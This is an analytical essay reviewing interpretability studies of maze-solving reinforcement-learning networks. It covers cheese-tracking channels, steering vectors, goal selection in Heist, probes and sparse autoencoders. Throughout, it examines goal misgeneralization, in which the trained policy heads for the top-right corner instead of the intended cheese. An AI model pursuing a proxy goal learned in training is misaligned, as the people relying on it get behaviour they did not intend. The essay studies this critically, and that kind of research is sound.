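The comparison between editing one channel and editing eleven is more reliable than either result alone, because both edits were evaluated with the same measure. Editing the seven effective channels gave intermediate results. Mini and colleagues emphasize that the multi-channel edits did better even though the single-channel edit used a larger value (+5.5 against +1.0). Comparing those values isn't quite fair, since eleven edits of +1.0 add up to 11. But the researchers had tuned the edit size in both cases, so a larger value in channel 55 would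 probably not have closed the gap. The results fit the idea that later layers combine the position from several channels.

### Where retargeting fails

The edits work best for targets near the route from the start to the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues edited the seven effective channels and plotted the average score against the target square's distance from this route, in steps. The score was about 0.9 for squares on the route and less than 0.3 for squares 25 steps away. If the agent had a 0.3 chance of making the right move at each step, its chance of completing a 25-step walk without a wrong move would be less than one in a trillion.

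The unedited network also has lower scores further from the route, since it tends to head for the corner. To allow for this, Mini and colleagues divided each of the edited network's scores by the corresponding unedited score. The average ratio was above 1 at every distance, so the edit still pulled the mouse towards distant squares, though often not hard enough to get it there. In some mazes, the edit didn't change the mouse's most probable path.

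Before these measurements, a commenter asked how often the team could send the mouse to the top left or bottom right of the largest mazes. A team member guessed, off the cuff, about 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, using about eleven edited activations. This is the closest the team came to giving an arrival rate. After trying three random mazes, the team also thought that larger mazes might be easier to retarget in, but in the later measurements scores fell as mazes got larger. This makes the effect of distance harder to isolate, because only large mazes have squares far from the route to the corner.

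If the later layers treat the edit as cheese, we should expect it to fail far from that route. The network is much less likely to go to real cheese when the cheese is far from the corner, so it should often ignore imitation cheese there too.

However, Mini and colleagues got higher scores when they put real cheese on each target square, with the activations unchanged, than with any of their edits. They conclude that the network has further cheese-seeking mechanisms that they haven't identified.

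This may well be true, but the comparison can't establish it. The edits affect at most eleven of the 128 channels that real cheese can affect. Each edit also puts one number in one place, whereas real cheese produces a natural pattern across many neighbouring activations. The crudeness of the edits could therefore explain some or all of the gap, even if the eleven channels carried everything the network uses about the cheese. A better test would copy all eleven channels from a run with cheese at the target into a run without cheese, then calculate the same score. If real cheese still did better, the difference would have to come from the other 117 channels, because the later layers have no other source of information. The team swapped channels this way for the resampling tests, but didn't report path probabilities for the swaps.

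The second resampling test provides a little evidence against there being many more cheese-tracking channels, because resampling random channels had almost the same effect wherever the donor's cheese was. But this result can't rule out a few more. If three of the other 117 channels carried the cheese's position, a random draw of eleven would miss all three about 74% of the time.

### From a position to a direction

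For the mouse to reach the cheese, the later layers have to combine the cheese's position with the layout of the walls to work out which way to go. This step can go wrong even if the eleven channels halfway through the network hold the right position. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* describes an example in the last convolutional layer, where many channels seem to correspond to directions such as "up" or "right" but are reliable only when the cheese is in the training region.

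The study focuses on channel 121 of this layer. The sum of its activations is high when the path to the cheese leads up. In eight example mazes, made by rotating two originals, the sum was above 35 in two and between about 1 and 10 in the other six. Unlike the patch in channel 55, this sum relates to the mouse's next move and depends on the walls as well as the cheese.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* reports an experiment on whether channel 121 affects the mouse, using 1,000 mazes with the cheese exactly in the bottom-right corner, where retargeting from the middle of the network is hardest. The original policy found the cheese in 40% of the mazes, and a version with modified values in channel 121 found it in 52%. That difference is too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size, so the channel contributes to the failure to find the cheese. It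 can't be the only cause, since the modified policy still missed the cheese in almost half the mazes and other channels in the layer behave similarly.

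## Do such edits change what the network seeks or only what it sees?

When an edited activation draws the mouse to an empty square, the network may still be seeking cheese but have false information about where it is, or the edit may have changed what the network seeks. Both explanations predict the same path through this maze. They predict different behavior in an agent that uses the cheese's position for more than one purpose, or that can check whether the cheese is really there.

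("Sees" is shorthand here. It means only that the network's activations carry information about something in the picture.)

Much of the evidence comes from steering vectors, which the team built from the network's activations on ordinary pictures instead of setting the numbers by hand.

### The cheese vector

Before anyone on the team had noticed channel 55, Alex Turner suggested running the network twice on the same maze, once with cheese and once without, and taking the difference. Mini and colleagues call this difference the cheese vector. Write $A(m, c, x)$ for the 32,768 activations at the layer with the cheese-tracking channels, when the maze is $m$, the cheese is at $c$ and the mouse is at $x$. With $x_0$ for the start square and $\varnothing$ for no cheese, the vector is

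$$v = A(m, c, x_0) - A(m, \varnothing, x_0).$$

At every later move, the team replaced $A(m,c,x)$ with $A(m,c,x) + \alpha v$ and ran the remaining layers on the result. Setting $\alpha = -1$ subtracts the vector and $\alpha = +1$ adds it.

Suppose the layer had only two activations, with values (1, 3) when there is cheese and (0, 2) when there isn't. The cheese vector would be (1, 1). If the activations at some later square were (0, 0), subtracting the vector would change them to (−1, −1).

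At the start square, the subtraction turns (1, 3) back into (0, 2), the same activations the network computes when there is no cheese, so the mouse has to behave as if there were none. But the activations also depend on the mouse's position, and the team kept subtracting the same vector after the mouse moved. Away from the start, the result needn't match the activations for any real picture, so the subtraction could easily have ruined the mouse's navigation.

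Still, the edit is closer to trivial than this suggests. Let $D(x) = A(m,c,x) - A(m,\varnothing,x)$ be the difference that the cheese makes when the mouse is at $x$. The cheese vector is $D(x_0)$, so after the subtraction the activations are

$$A(m,c,x) - v = A(m,\varnothing,x) + \big[D(x) - D(x_0)\big].$$

The first term is what the network would compute with no cheese in the maze. The bracket is an error term that can be nonzero only for activations that depend on both the cheese and the mouse. Cheese in the middle of the picture affects only a block of about 10 by 10 activations in each channel at this layer, and the mouse should affect a block of about the same size. If the cheese is more than about 16 maze squares from both the mouse and the start, horizontally or vertically, the blocks don't overlap and the error is zero. At shorter distances there may be some error, but only in the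 activations around the cheese.

Mini and colleagues measured the effect at the decision squares of 100 mazes. Subtracting the vector lowered the median probability of the move towards the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03. Most of the lost probability went to the move towards the corner, and the mouse was hardly more likely to stand still or turn back. The probability of the move towards the cheese rose noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005. Adding the vector had almost no effect, and tuning $\alpha$ made no appreciable difference.

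The mouse still navigated competently after subtracting the cheese vector, whereas random numbers about as large as the vector's entries made its moves incoherent. So the cheese vector isn't just noise. But its nonzero entries all lie around the cheese. If the random numbers covered the whole layer, they disturbed much more of the maze, and random numbers restricted to the area around the cheese would have been a fairer comparison.

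The result extends beyond the *n* = 5 network. Turner had avoided looking at the other fourteen networks, and predicted with 80% confidence that the subtraction would visibly work in at least seven of them. It worked in every network that ever goes out of its way for cheese, although the *n* = 2 network does so too rarely for the effect to be clear. The *n* = 1 network never does, so the subtraction had no cheese-seeking to reduce.

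### Hiding the cheese

The team first thought that the vector might represent a general motivation to get cheese. Adding it should then have made the mouse pursue the cheese more strongly, particularly in mazes where it normally ignores the cheese, but it did not. Peli Grietzer then suggested that subtracting the vector hides cheese at one particular place in the picture from the network. This would explain why adding the vector does nothing, since a network that already has the cheese's position may gain little from a stronger signal.

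Grietzer's idea predicts that a vector from one maze will work in another if the cheese is in the same place, however different the walls are. A vector that reduced interest in cheese generally should work wherever the cheese is. Subtracting the vector from the maze with random seed 0 made the mouse ignore the cheese in seed 795, where the cheese is in the same place, but had no effect in seed 3, where it is elsewhere. Mini and colleagues found that vectors often transfer when the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. Moving the cheese two squares shifts it by little more than one activation at this layer, so the vector would still cover much of the area where the cheese has its effect.

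The idea also predicts that subtracting the vector will have the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. Mini and colleagues compared the two at every square of several mazes. In the mazes from seeds 0 and 12, the action probabilities were almost identical, but in seed 7 they differed. They conclude that hiding the cheese is an important approximation to what the vector does but does not fully explain it.

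In seed 7, subtracting the vector and removing the cheese lead the mouse to move differently. At this layer, the two edits differ only by the error term $D(x) - D(x_0)$, so in seed 7 that term must be large enough to change the mouse's moves. This means that some activations around the cheese depend on where the mouse is. Since this explains the mismatch, seed 7 isn't evidence that the vector also reduces motivation.

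The team's emphasis changed between their two accounts. In the forum post, they stressed that the subtraction does not make the policy act as if it can't see the cheese. In the later paper, they presented the same comparisons but wrote in the heading that the subtraction probably removes the ability to see cheese at a location.

Two observations from other networks fit Grietzer's explanation less well. In the *n* = 6 network, adding the cheese vector did increase cheese-seeking in seed 0. In the *n* = 14 network, the mouse weakly avoided the cheese after the vector was subtracted, whereas a mouse with no information about the cheese should be indifferent to it. Turner suggests that the coefficient may have been too large in the *n* = 14 case. This is plausible, because if the cheese changes the activations less when the mouse is at some squares than when it is at the start, subtracting the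 full vector at those squares removes too much. Each observation comes from a single illustrated maze, so neither is strong evidence against Grietzer's explanation.

### The top-right vector

In March 2023 a colleague told Turner that if this method were as general as Turner hoped, the maze network should have more than one such vector. Turner had already failed to find others in January. He decided that he would become much more pessimistic if he couldn't find one within a day. He thought for five minutes and tried his first idea, which worked, though he had given it a 30% chance.

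The idea came from something Grietzer had noticed. Many mazes don't fill the whole picture, and the mouse is more strongly drawn to the top right when the maze's highest reachable square on that side is closer to the picture's own corner. Turner therefore made a second version $m'$ of each maze, with an added corridor leading up to that corner, and left the cheese and the mouse where they were:

$$w = A(m', c, x_0) - A(m, c, x_0).$$

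(The formula printed in the paper has the two mazes the other way round and removes the cheese from one of them. The paper's picture of the two mazes and Turner's post both describe the version given here.)

Across 100 mazes, adding this top-right vector made the mouse more likely to choose the path to the corner at the decision square. In seed 0, the unedited mouse usually ended up in a dead end below the corner, but with the vector added it went all the way up. Adding half the vector had only a minor effect there. With the vector at ten times its normal size, the mouse still behaved fairly sensibly, but at twenty times it went down or left almost everywhere. In smaller mazes, the vector often had no effect.

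Subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse less likely to go to that corner, which surprised the team. So each vector works in only one direction, the cheese vector when subtracted and the top-right vector when added, and Turner wrote that he wished he knew why.

Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks the priority of going to the top right, and that the vector raises this priority. If so, the edit changes what the network seeks. But by the same algebra as for the cheese vector, $A(m,c,x_0) + w$ at the start square is exactly $A(m',c,x_0)$, so adding the vector gives the later layers the activations for a maze with an extra corridor. Grietzer had already observed that a real corridor of this kind attracts the mouse, so the vector may work by making the network see a corridor that isn't there.

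This could also explain why each vector works in only one direction. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector both move the activations towards those for an ordinary picture, the first without cheese and the second with a corridor. The reverse edits correspond to no picture, since they would have to add cheese where there already is some, or remove a corridor that was never there. The later layers weren't trained on such activations, so there is little reason to expect the opposite behaviour. The *n* = 6 result shows that the rule can't be universal.

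The top-right vector's failures also look more like the result of a misplaced object than a raised priority. When Turner added the vector from seed 0 to seed 2, the mouse went to the corner as intended. In seed 28, the same vector made the mouse go up and then right, but it didn't quite reach the corner. When he added a vector from a very small maze, seed 1, to the much larger seed 60, the mouse navigated competently to the middle of the maze. A higher priority for the corner should have sent it to the corner. However, a small maze takes up only part of the picture, so a change near its top right could easily fall near the middle of a larger maze.

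One could check this by adding the vector in $m$ and comparing the mouse's moves with its unedited moves in $m'$. If the moves matched at most squares, as they did for the hidden cheese in seeds 0 and 12, there would be little left for the team's suggestion about priorities to explain.

The two vectors also work together. When the team subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at once, the mouse ignored the cheese and headed for the corner. They were surprised that the edits didn't interfere, and Turner took this as encouraging for similar edits in language models. The result is less surprising in this network because cheese and corridor are usually in different parts of the picture. The vectors therefore mostly change different activations, and together they should approximate a picture with both changes. Cheese close to the corner would be a harder test, and the team claims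 only that the vectors sometimes don't interfere.

### The dispute over channel 55

Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the network's "cheese-seeking motivation". A commenter on their forum post asked why they didn't say that the channel encodes the agent's belief about where the cheese is. The commenter pointed out that when someone moves the cheese, the agent's model of the cheese's location is what should straightforwardly change.

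Grietzer replied that the channels gate slightly different computations, each encouraging the mouse to pursue cheese under different conditions. He gave channels 42 and 88 as examples, and editing them has different effects, which is evidence for his view.

But this evidence is about how later layers use the channels, and two circuits could use the same belief differently. The resampling experiments suggest that the channels themselves mostly encode the cheese's position. It therefore seems natural to call the channels a belief and the circuits they feed a motivation, which is compatible with Grietzer's reply.

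Another team member defended the original wording. They wrote that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the network's computation attracts the agent to a certain place, which moves with the cheese when there is any. Channel 55 is one component of this computation, so changing the channel changes the motivation. They added that any motivation must ultimately consist of parts that aren't motivations themselves, so someone who examines one part in isolation will always be tempted to say that it merely records where the cheese is, and to ask where the real motivation is.

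CatGoddess agreed with this and accepted that changing the agent's belief about the cheese redirects the mouse. But they objected that editing beliefs won't give dependable control of a more capable agent. If an agent is smart enough and makes complicated plans, there may be no reliable way to work out which false belief would produce a particular behaviour, such as putting the red balls in the blue basket. CatGoddess thought other parts of an agent might allow such control, and would reserve the word "values" for those parts. A utility function is the classic example, though they noted that reinforcement-learning agents might not have one.

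This objection seems essentially right to me, and the maze shows why. If someone can change only where a cheese-seeking agent believes the cheese is, they can send the agent to any square but can't make it carry the cheese to a friend. A capable agent would also notice on arrival that there was no cheese, and might search elsewhere. The cheese policy never does this, since it has no memory and the experimenter repeats the edit at every step.

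The team member agreed that retargeting probably wouldn't be practical for controlling very capable systems. They were more interested in how training produces motivational circuits, and in new steering techniques that might come out of the work. The remaining disagreement was partly about what "wants" means. Turner says that a network "wants X" if something in it contextually influences the policy to steer towards X. On this definition, almost any successful retargeting changes what the network wants, even if it works entirely through a false belief.

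### Direction channels near the output

If the channels in the middle of the network carry the cheese's position, the choice between cheese and corner must happen somewhere later. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* shows the result of that choice in the last convolutional layer. The study first compared activations in two mazes that differ by a single wall, so that the path to the cheese leads up in one and right in the other. Channel 121, the "up" channel described earlier, differed strongly between them.

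To see how the channel behaves elsewhere, the study put the mouse on the decision square of large mazes and kept only mazes where the channel's activations added up to more than 30. The cheese was inside the 5 by 5 training region in 1,000 of these mazes and outside it in the other 1,000.

| When channel 121's sum is above 30 | Cheese inside the region | Cheese outside the region |
|---|---|---|
| Path to the cheese leads up | 99.5% | 39.1% |
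| Path to the corner leads up | 0.5% | 60.9% |
| Mouse's most likely path leads up | 99.7% | 95.1% |

Inside the region, a high sum almost always means the cheese is up. Outside it, the channel more often indicates the direction of the corner, and the mouse usually goes up anyway. Channel 73 shows nearly the same pattern for "right". Outside the region, the path to the cheese led right in only 33% of the selected mazes, yet the mouse went right in 98%. According to the study, decision squares inside the region are closer to both the cheese and the corner, so the comparison exaggerates the contrast somewhat.

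The study's interpretation is that the final layers treat a high value in channel 121 as "the path to the cheese is up", which is no longer true when the cheese is far from the corner. On this account, the mouse goes to the corner because of a false belief about the way to the cheese. But the numbers fit "go up" at least as well. Outside the region, a high value matches the mouse's move far more often than it matches the direction of the cheese. During training the two nearly always agreed, so training gave the network no reason to represent them separately. (The 95% partly reflects the channel's own influence, since the study selected mazes where the channel was high and the channel pushes the mouse up.)

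The earlier experiment with the cheese in the bottom-right corner supports the same reading. It set all of channel 121 to zero in 15 by 15 mazes. The edited mouse found the cheese in 15.7% of mazes where the original missed it, but missed it in 3.5% where the original found it. If the channel only pulled the mouse towards the top-right corner, removing it should rarely have made the mouse miss the cheese. A general push upwards would explain both results, since the route to the bottom right sometimes leads up for a stretch.

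The study tested only channels 121 and 73 on random mazes. Setting sixteen important channels to zero in one maze changed the action probabilities a lot, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. This was a crude test, because some of these channels never come close to zero in normal runs. High values in channel 121 appear only around the mouse, which suggests the channel concerns the mouse's next move. In the Sokoban network described in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026), by contrast, direction channels mark which way a box will go from each location.

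The study proposes that many components each push the network towards a move, some towards the cheese and some towards the corner, and that the last layers add up these pushes. A commenter recognized this as essentially the picture in shard theory, and the study's author agreed. The author's explanation for how this arose, which they called a wild guess, is that the mouse may first have learned to go to the corner and then been corrected towards the cheese, with training ending before the old tendency disappeared.

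The network seems to detect the cheese even when it heads for the corner. Channel 55 marks the cheese in different parts of the maze, including places far from the corner, yet by the last convolutional layer the direction channels often point to the corner. The cheese vector and the channel 55 edits therefore change an input to the choice between cheese and corner. To change how the network makes that choice, an edit would have to act on the computation between that input and the direction channels.

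### How to separate the two readings

Another commenter under the first post was fairly sure that subtracting the cheese vector stops the agent from seeing the cheese, and suggested trying it at every layer. Subtracting it from the pixels just deletes the cheese from the picture. The commenter expected the subtraction to keep working while the network is mostly decoding the image, so the layer where it stops working would be where the agent has started to plan. Turner says the team did subtract the vector at every available layer, but only to pick one that looked interesting.

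This test would be worth doing systematically, but it would find where the network combines the cheese's position with the mouse's, which is not quite the same as where seeing ends. At the start square, the subtraction reproduces the no-cheese activations at every layer, including the last. At other squares, it fails when the effect of the cheese depends on where the mouse is, as it must once the network has started to work out which way to go. But the subtraction would also work at a layer that represented how much the cheese attracts the mouse, as long as this didn't depend on the mouse's position, and the edit would then be changing a motivation.

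A better experiment would use a network that needs the cheese's position for two opposite purposes. One could train the same architecture on mazes where the colour of the border shows whether the cheese is worth +10 or −10, with some other target to reach when it is harmful. The network would have to approach cheese in one kind of maze and avoid it in the other. The experimenter would then find the cheese-tracking channels, place a false cheese signal on an empty square, and see what the mouse does when the border means "avoid":

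- If the edit changes a belief about where the cheese is, the mouse should steer clear of the empty square.
- If the edit directly creates an attraction to a place, the mouse should go there regardless of the border.

The cheese vector allows a similar test. Suppose the experimenter subtracts it in a maze where the cheese is harmful and lies on one of two equally long routes to the other target. If the subtraction hides the cheese, the mouse should stop avoiding that route. If it only weakens the desire for cheese, the mouse should avoid the route as before. Neither description would fit well if the network keeps separate position channels for the two kinds of maze, which it might. Resampling channels between the two kinds would reveal this.

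A belief should affect everything an agent does with the information. Anthropic applied a related standard to language models and found that directly editing a model's internals did not implant genuine beliefs.

One can also look for a motivational edit in the existing cheese policy. The experimenter would collect many mazes where the mouse pursues the cheese and many where it ignores equally visible cheese, matching the two groups for the cheese's position and the direction of the mouse's next move. Subtracting the second group's average activations from the first's would give a steering vector for pursuit, with information about position and direction largely cancelled out. Suppose adding this vector made the mouse seek cheese anywhere in new mazes, subtracting it made the mouse ignore cheese, and the cheese-tracking channels stayed the same in both cases. The edit would then have changed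 what the network seeks without changing what it sees.

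## How does a network with several targets in sequence mark the next one?

Langosco and colleagues trained the cheese policies on a single target, and the corner became an unintended second one. Heist, another Procgen game, has several targets in each full level. The agent has to reach a gem in a maze, but up to three locks block the way, and each opens only with the key of its colour. When all three locks are present, the agent must collect the blue key, then the green, then the red, before it can reach the gem.

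A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock, studied how a network trained on this game chooses between its targets. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a post by the same author, summarizes the results. The network has 5 convolutional layers, compared with 15 in the cheese policies. Its design follows the network in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), which, like the cheese policies, had no memory. The author trained it with PPO for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels, because such a small network didn't learn the game from the usual few hundred fixed levels. Its final average reward was 9.99, where the gem is worth 10.

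*Searching for Goals*, a study of an agent that plays the game Craftax, starts from the idea that an agent might track its active goal in its activations. A network without memory can't carry a goal from one step to the next, but it doesn't need to in Heist, because the game displays the keys the agent has collected in the top right corner of the screen. Each picture therefore contains enough information to work out the next target.

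The agent usually follows the order even when it doesn't have to. In a maze with no locks, where it could have walked straight to the gem, it collected the blue key first about 93% of the time.

### One object at a time

The first experiment used a T-shaped maze with the agent at the base and one object at the end of an arm. The policy ran once, and the picture at every step was made in four versions that differed only in whether the object was the blue key, the green key, the red key or the gem. Averaging each channel's activations over all positions in each version gives four curves per channel, one for each object, that show how the average changes as the agent walks.

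The curves for different objects rose and fell together but at different heights. Their average correlation between objects was 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in the next layer, conv4a. The author concludes that the same channels respond to every object, and that the level of activation distinguishes the objects.

The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because correlation does not depend on the height of a curve. Suppose a channel's average over four steps would be 2, 3, 5, 4 with no object in the maze, and the channel adds 1 only for a blue key. The blue curve is then 3, 4, 6, 5 and the other three are 2, 3, 5, 4. The blue curve's correlation with each of the others is exactly 1, even though the channel responds only to blue keys. The four pictures differ in only a few pixels, so we should expect high correlations however the network tells the objects apart.

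The heights are better evidence because the plots show channels with separate levels for the different objects, which a detector for a single colour wouldn't produce. But the plotted channels were those whose averages varied most between objects, so they may not be typical.

### Adding one number everywhere

If the level of activation identifies the target, shifting that level should change the target. The author tested this by adding the same number to every activation in every channel of a layer. The tests used a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm, and varied which object was in which arm.

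With no offset, the agent collected the blue key 93% of the time. With an offset of +4.8 in conv4a, it went for the green key 94% of the time, and with −5.8 it went for the red key 52% of the time. It still navigated competently, but at extreme offsets it more often collected nothing. Steering vectors like those that Mini and colleagues used were far less effective here.

The green result is remarkable because the edit contains no information about where the green key is. Damage can't easily explain it, because if the offset had only destroyed the preference for blue, the other three objects would each get about a third of the runs. The red result, at 52%, is closer to that level and so less convincing. Both figures are the best from a range of offsets, so they are slightly inflated.

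Offsets worked in the other convolutional layers too, but with a different pattern. In conv2a, an offset of +0.30 sent the agent to the red key 75% of the time, and +0.40 sent it to the gem 12.2% of the time. Steering towards the gem worked best in the first layer, conv1a, where it peaked at 50%, compared with 3% in conv4a. The author acknowledges that it is hard to predict which offset will lead to which object.

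### Areas still to be visited

To find out why the level matters, the author tracked the activations through whole episodes. In the channels that varied most, the average activation jumped up each time the agent collected an object. In channel 18 of conv4a, it started at −12.6 and ended at −0.8. A map of this channel is strongly negative along the parts of the maze where the agent still has to go. When the agent collects an object, the values around that object rise to nearly zero. The author calls this spatial gating.

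This may explain the offsets, because raising all the activations makes them resemble those from later in the game, when the agent already has the blue key and the green one is next. The size is plausible, since +4.8 is about 40% of the total rise in channel 18. But larger positive offsets should then lead to the red key and then the gem, whereas in conv4a reaching the red key took a negative offset. The author is unsure why, and suggests there may be some kind of wraparound. The conv2a results fit better, because a positive offset leads to the red key and a slightly larger one leads to the gem.

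The author tested spatial gating by setting activations to zero in chosen regions. When they did this to three of the four arms in the cross maze and left the walls alone, the agent went to the remaining arm in 100% of tests. When they shuffled the objects between arms, the agent still avoided the zeroed regions, whatever was in them.

Editing 13 of the 32 channels was enough to keep the agent out of a zeroed region every time. The author found this set by removing channels from the edit one at a time. Leaving out a single channel from the set lowered the success rate by up to 25%. This search yields only one working set, so there may be others.

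The thesis describes the negative values in two conflicting ways. It says that they mark regions worth visiting, but also that they suppress future targets, with the suppression lifting as the agent completes each one. If the values suppressed a target, setting them to zero should make the agent more likely to go there. The agent stayed away, so the first description is better.

But the experiment doesn't show that the negative values attract the agent, because setting a region to zero removes its positive values too. With all 32 channels zeroed, the layer holds no information about what is in that arm, so we would expect the agent to go somewhere else. Like subtracting the cheese vector, the edit may only hide the object.

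In the cheese policy, a ReLU turns negative values into zeros before the next convolution. If the same happens after conv4a, −12.6 and −0.8 both reach the later layers as zero, so the zeroing must have its effect by removing positive values. A flat offset would still have an effect, because it pushes some activations across zero. To help settle whether the negative values matter, one could set only the negative values in an arm to zero, or write negative values into an empty arm and see whether the agent goes there.

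Even if negative values mark the areas still to be visited, they don't explain how the network picks the next target. At the start of an episode, the areas around all the remaining objects should be negative, yet the agent nearly always goes to the blue key. The order must come from something else, possibly how negative each area is or a separate signal for each colour.

The offset edit is better evidence about how the network chooses a target, because it changes every position equally and so can't work by hiding one object. It may still work by making the network respond as if the agent already had the blue key. One could test this by keeping the offset in place after the agent takes the green key. If the agent then went to the red key and ignored the blue one, that would support the explanation that the offset imitates a later stage of the game. If it went back for the blue key, the offset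 would look more like a change in preference.

### Does the network find the goal first and the direction later?

The author also trained linear probes on each layer to read off which object is the current target and which direction to move in. The table lists layers from input to output and includes four of the five convolutional layers. The "fc" layers are fully connected, so each of their activations can depend on the whole picture.

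| Layer | Accuracy for direction | Accuracy for target |
|---|---|---|
| conv1a | 25.1% | 20.0% |
| conv2a | 42.7% | 96.6% |
| conv3a | 63.6% | 99.3% |
| conv4a | 51.7% | 97.6% |
| fc1 | 62.9% | 87.5% |
| fc2 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| fc3 | 21.1% | 20.4% |

According to *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, the network's convolutional layers identify the goal, and its fully connected layers then turn it into a direction.

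Target accuracy peaks at conv3a and then declines, which fits the idea that the network finds the goal first and the direction later. But in that case, most of the increase in direction accuracy should come after conv3a. Instead, direction accuracy rises 38.5 percentage points between conv1a and conv3a, reaching 63.6%, and the best later layer adds only 3.7 points. The network seems more likely to work on both at once and then gradually discard the target.

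The dip to 51.7% at conv4a doesn't fit a steady build-up either. Unless some connection bypasses conv4a, all the information about direction that reaches fc1 and fc2 passes through it, so conv4a must hold that information in a form that a linear probe couldn't easily read.

The values near 20% are probably failures of the probes. At fc3, the network produces the action probabilities that determine the agent's moves, and the agent reaches the gem almost every time, so the direction should be easy to read there. The thesis instead says that both kinds of information collapse at fc3 as the network compresses them into those probabilities. In conv1a, single channels detect particular objects with over 90% accuracy (five for blue keys, five for red keys and three for the gem). A probe with access to the whole layer could have relied on those channels alone, so its 20.0% is weak evidence of what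 the layer contains.

The high accuracies for the target also have a simpler explanation. Because the order of the keys is fixed, the next target follows from which keys the agent has already collected, which the picture shows. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the collected keys, even if the network didn't represent the current target. The cross maze would allow a better test, because about 7% of the time the agent doesn't collect the blue key first. If the probe identified the object the agent was heading for in those runs, it would be detecting something about the agent's choice, but if it still identified the blue key, it would only be detecting what the picture shows.

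The author uses the two stages to explain why edits to the convolutional layers work, arguing that earlier edits would disrupt the network's representation of its surroundings and later ones would disrupt its movement. Yet offsets steered the agent to the gem most often at conv1a. The author suggests that such an early edit bypasses the learned order. That may be true, but it would mean that early edits aren't just disruptive.

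### What the sparse autoencoders added

A channel that responds to four objects might be mixing four separate features, which is common and is called polysemanticity. Sparse autoencoders can sometimes separate these features. The author trained five autoencoders on conv3a and five on conv4a, each with four times as many features as the layer had channels. The author expected to find different features for different objects.

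The autoencoders' features showed the same shifts in level between stages of the game as the original channels. The agent performed at 99.6% of its original level when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the activations in conv4a, and at 102% in conv3a, so poor reconstruction doesn't explain the shifts.

To compare features with channels more directly, the author used a fork-shaped maze with an object at the end of each arm. They set one channel to a fixed value at a single position and recorded which object the agent went to. Different ranges of values in the same channel sent the agent to different objects, and the same was true of individual autoencoder features.

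The author takes this as confirmation that the network reuses its channels and that the pattern isn't a product of polysemanticity. The result is some evidence, but an autoencoder with too weak a penalty on active features can reconstruct a layer almost perfectly by roughly copying its channels. Its features would then behave like the channels regardless of what the network was doing. To rule this out, we would need to know how many features were active at once.

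As the author points out, another weakness of the single-position edits is that most of the values that worked were well above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. The edits therefore show how the learned weights respond to extreme inputs, but may reveal little about how the network normally chooses. If strongly negative values mark the places to visit, as in spatial gating, it is also odd that an extremely high value attracts the agent. The author considers the zeroing experiments stronger causal evidence because zero is within the normal range. That is true of each activation separately, but a whole region of zeros in every channel may never occur in an ordinary game.

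### Shared levels and dedicated channels

The thesis contrasts this coding with the eleven cheese-tracking channels. It suggests that a network with one target can dedicate channels to it, while a network with several targets reuses the same channels at different levels.

The contrast is smaller than it sounds. Mini and colleagues described the cheese policy's goal representations as redundant and distributed, and the Heist network also has dedicated detectors in its first layer, which later layers combine. According to the post, ablating individual cheese channels could retarget the cheese policy, but zeroing channel 55 only made the mouse slightly less drawn to cheese. Retargeting worked by writing a high value at the chosen location.

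The two studies also used different measurements. The cheese-policy study looked for bright patches that moved with the cheese, whereas the T-maze experiment averaged each channel over all its positions, which can easily hide a small patch. Channel 55, one of the clearest cheese-tracking channels, is about 0.8 higher at the cheese than elsewhere. If the patch covered four of the channel's 256 activations, it would raise the average by only about 0.013, so the channel would hardly stand out by the measure used in the thesis.

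Besides the number of targets, the networks differ in size, training data and game. A layer with 32 channels has less room for separate object detectors than one with 128, so lack of room may be why the small network shares channels. The author acknowledges that a full-size network might have learned something different. Most of the results come from one of the 60 copies of the network that the author saved during training. Spatial gating appeared in other copies too, but the roles of particular channels drifted, so channel 18 and the set of 13 may not have the same roles in other copies. Training the 15-layer network on Heist and the 5-layer one on the cheese maze, then measuring all the networks in the same way, would show whether the number of targets explains the difference.

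## Do transformers trained on written-out mazes hold a map of the maze?

A transformer that reads mazes as text receives each one as a shuffled list of connections, whereas the cheese policies and the Heist network receive pictures. To hold a map of a new maze, the transformer would have to build it from that list. In 2023 Ivanitskiy and colleagues gave the first evidence that some of these transformers do.

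Later papers sometimes credit the finding to others. For example, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to Nolte and colleagues (2024) in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, but the results they list (a map in the activations at a single token, spatial structure in the embeddings, and "adjacency heads") are from the 2023 paper.

### Two models, hallway and jirpy

Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained many transformers and focused on two. The smaller model, hallway, has 1.2 million parameters and six layers with four attention heads each. They trained it on three million "forkless" mazes, in which no cell has more than two connections, so the only decision is which direction to take at the start. The larger model, jirpy, has 9.6 million parameters and twelve layers with sixteen heads each. They trained it on mazes of varying sizes that had forks.

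(A table in the paper's appendix has the two parameter counts the wrong way round. A standard transformer layer has about $12d^2$ parameters, where $d$ is the length of the residual-stream vector. With $d = 256$ and twelve layers, that makes 9.4 million for jirpy, which fits the main text. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, in *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, the poster for the paper, also give 9.6 million for jirpy.)

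The table shows how often each model wrote exactly the shortest path.

| Mazes | hallway, 6 by 6 | jirpy, 6 by 6 | hallway, 7 by 7 | jirpy, 7 by 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forkless | 38.3% | 38.7% | 36.3% | 52.7% |
| Branching, no loops | 24.2% | 82.4% | 36.7% | 29.3% |
| Branching, some loops | 24.2% | 70.7% | 17.6% | 21.1% |

Mazes with loops can have several equally short paths, so the last row understates both models somewhat.

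On 6 by 6 branching mazes, jirpy is right 82.4% of the time and hallway only 24.2%. Hallway's low score is expected because its training mazes had no forks, but it also gets only 38.3% of forkless mazes right. A program that picked a direction at random and followed the corridor would get at least half of these right. Ivanitskiy and colleagues suggest that the prompts for 6 by 6 mazes may be shorter than those hallway was trained on, although its score on 7 by 7 forkless mazes is no better. Jirpy's score falls to 29.3% on 7 by 7 branching mazes. Its training mazes were densely connected only within a 6 by 6 part of the grid.

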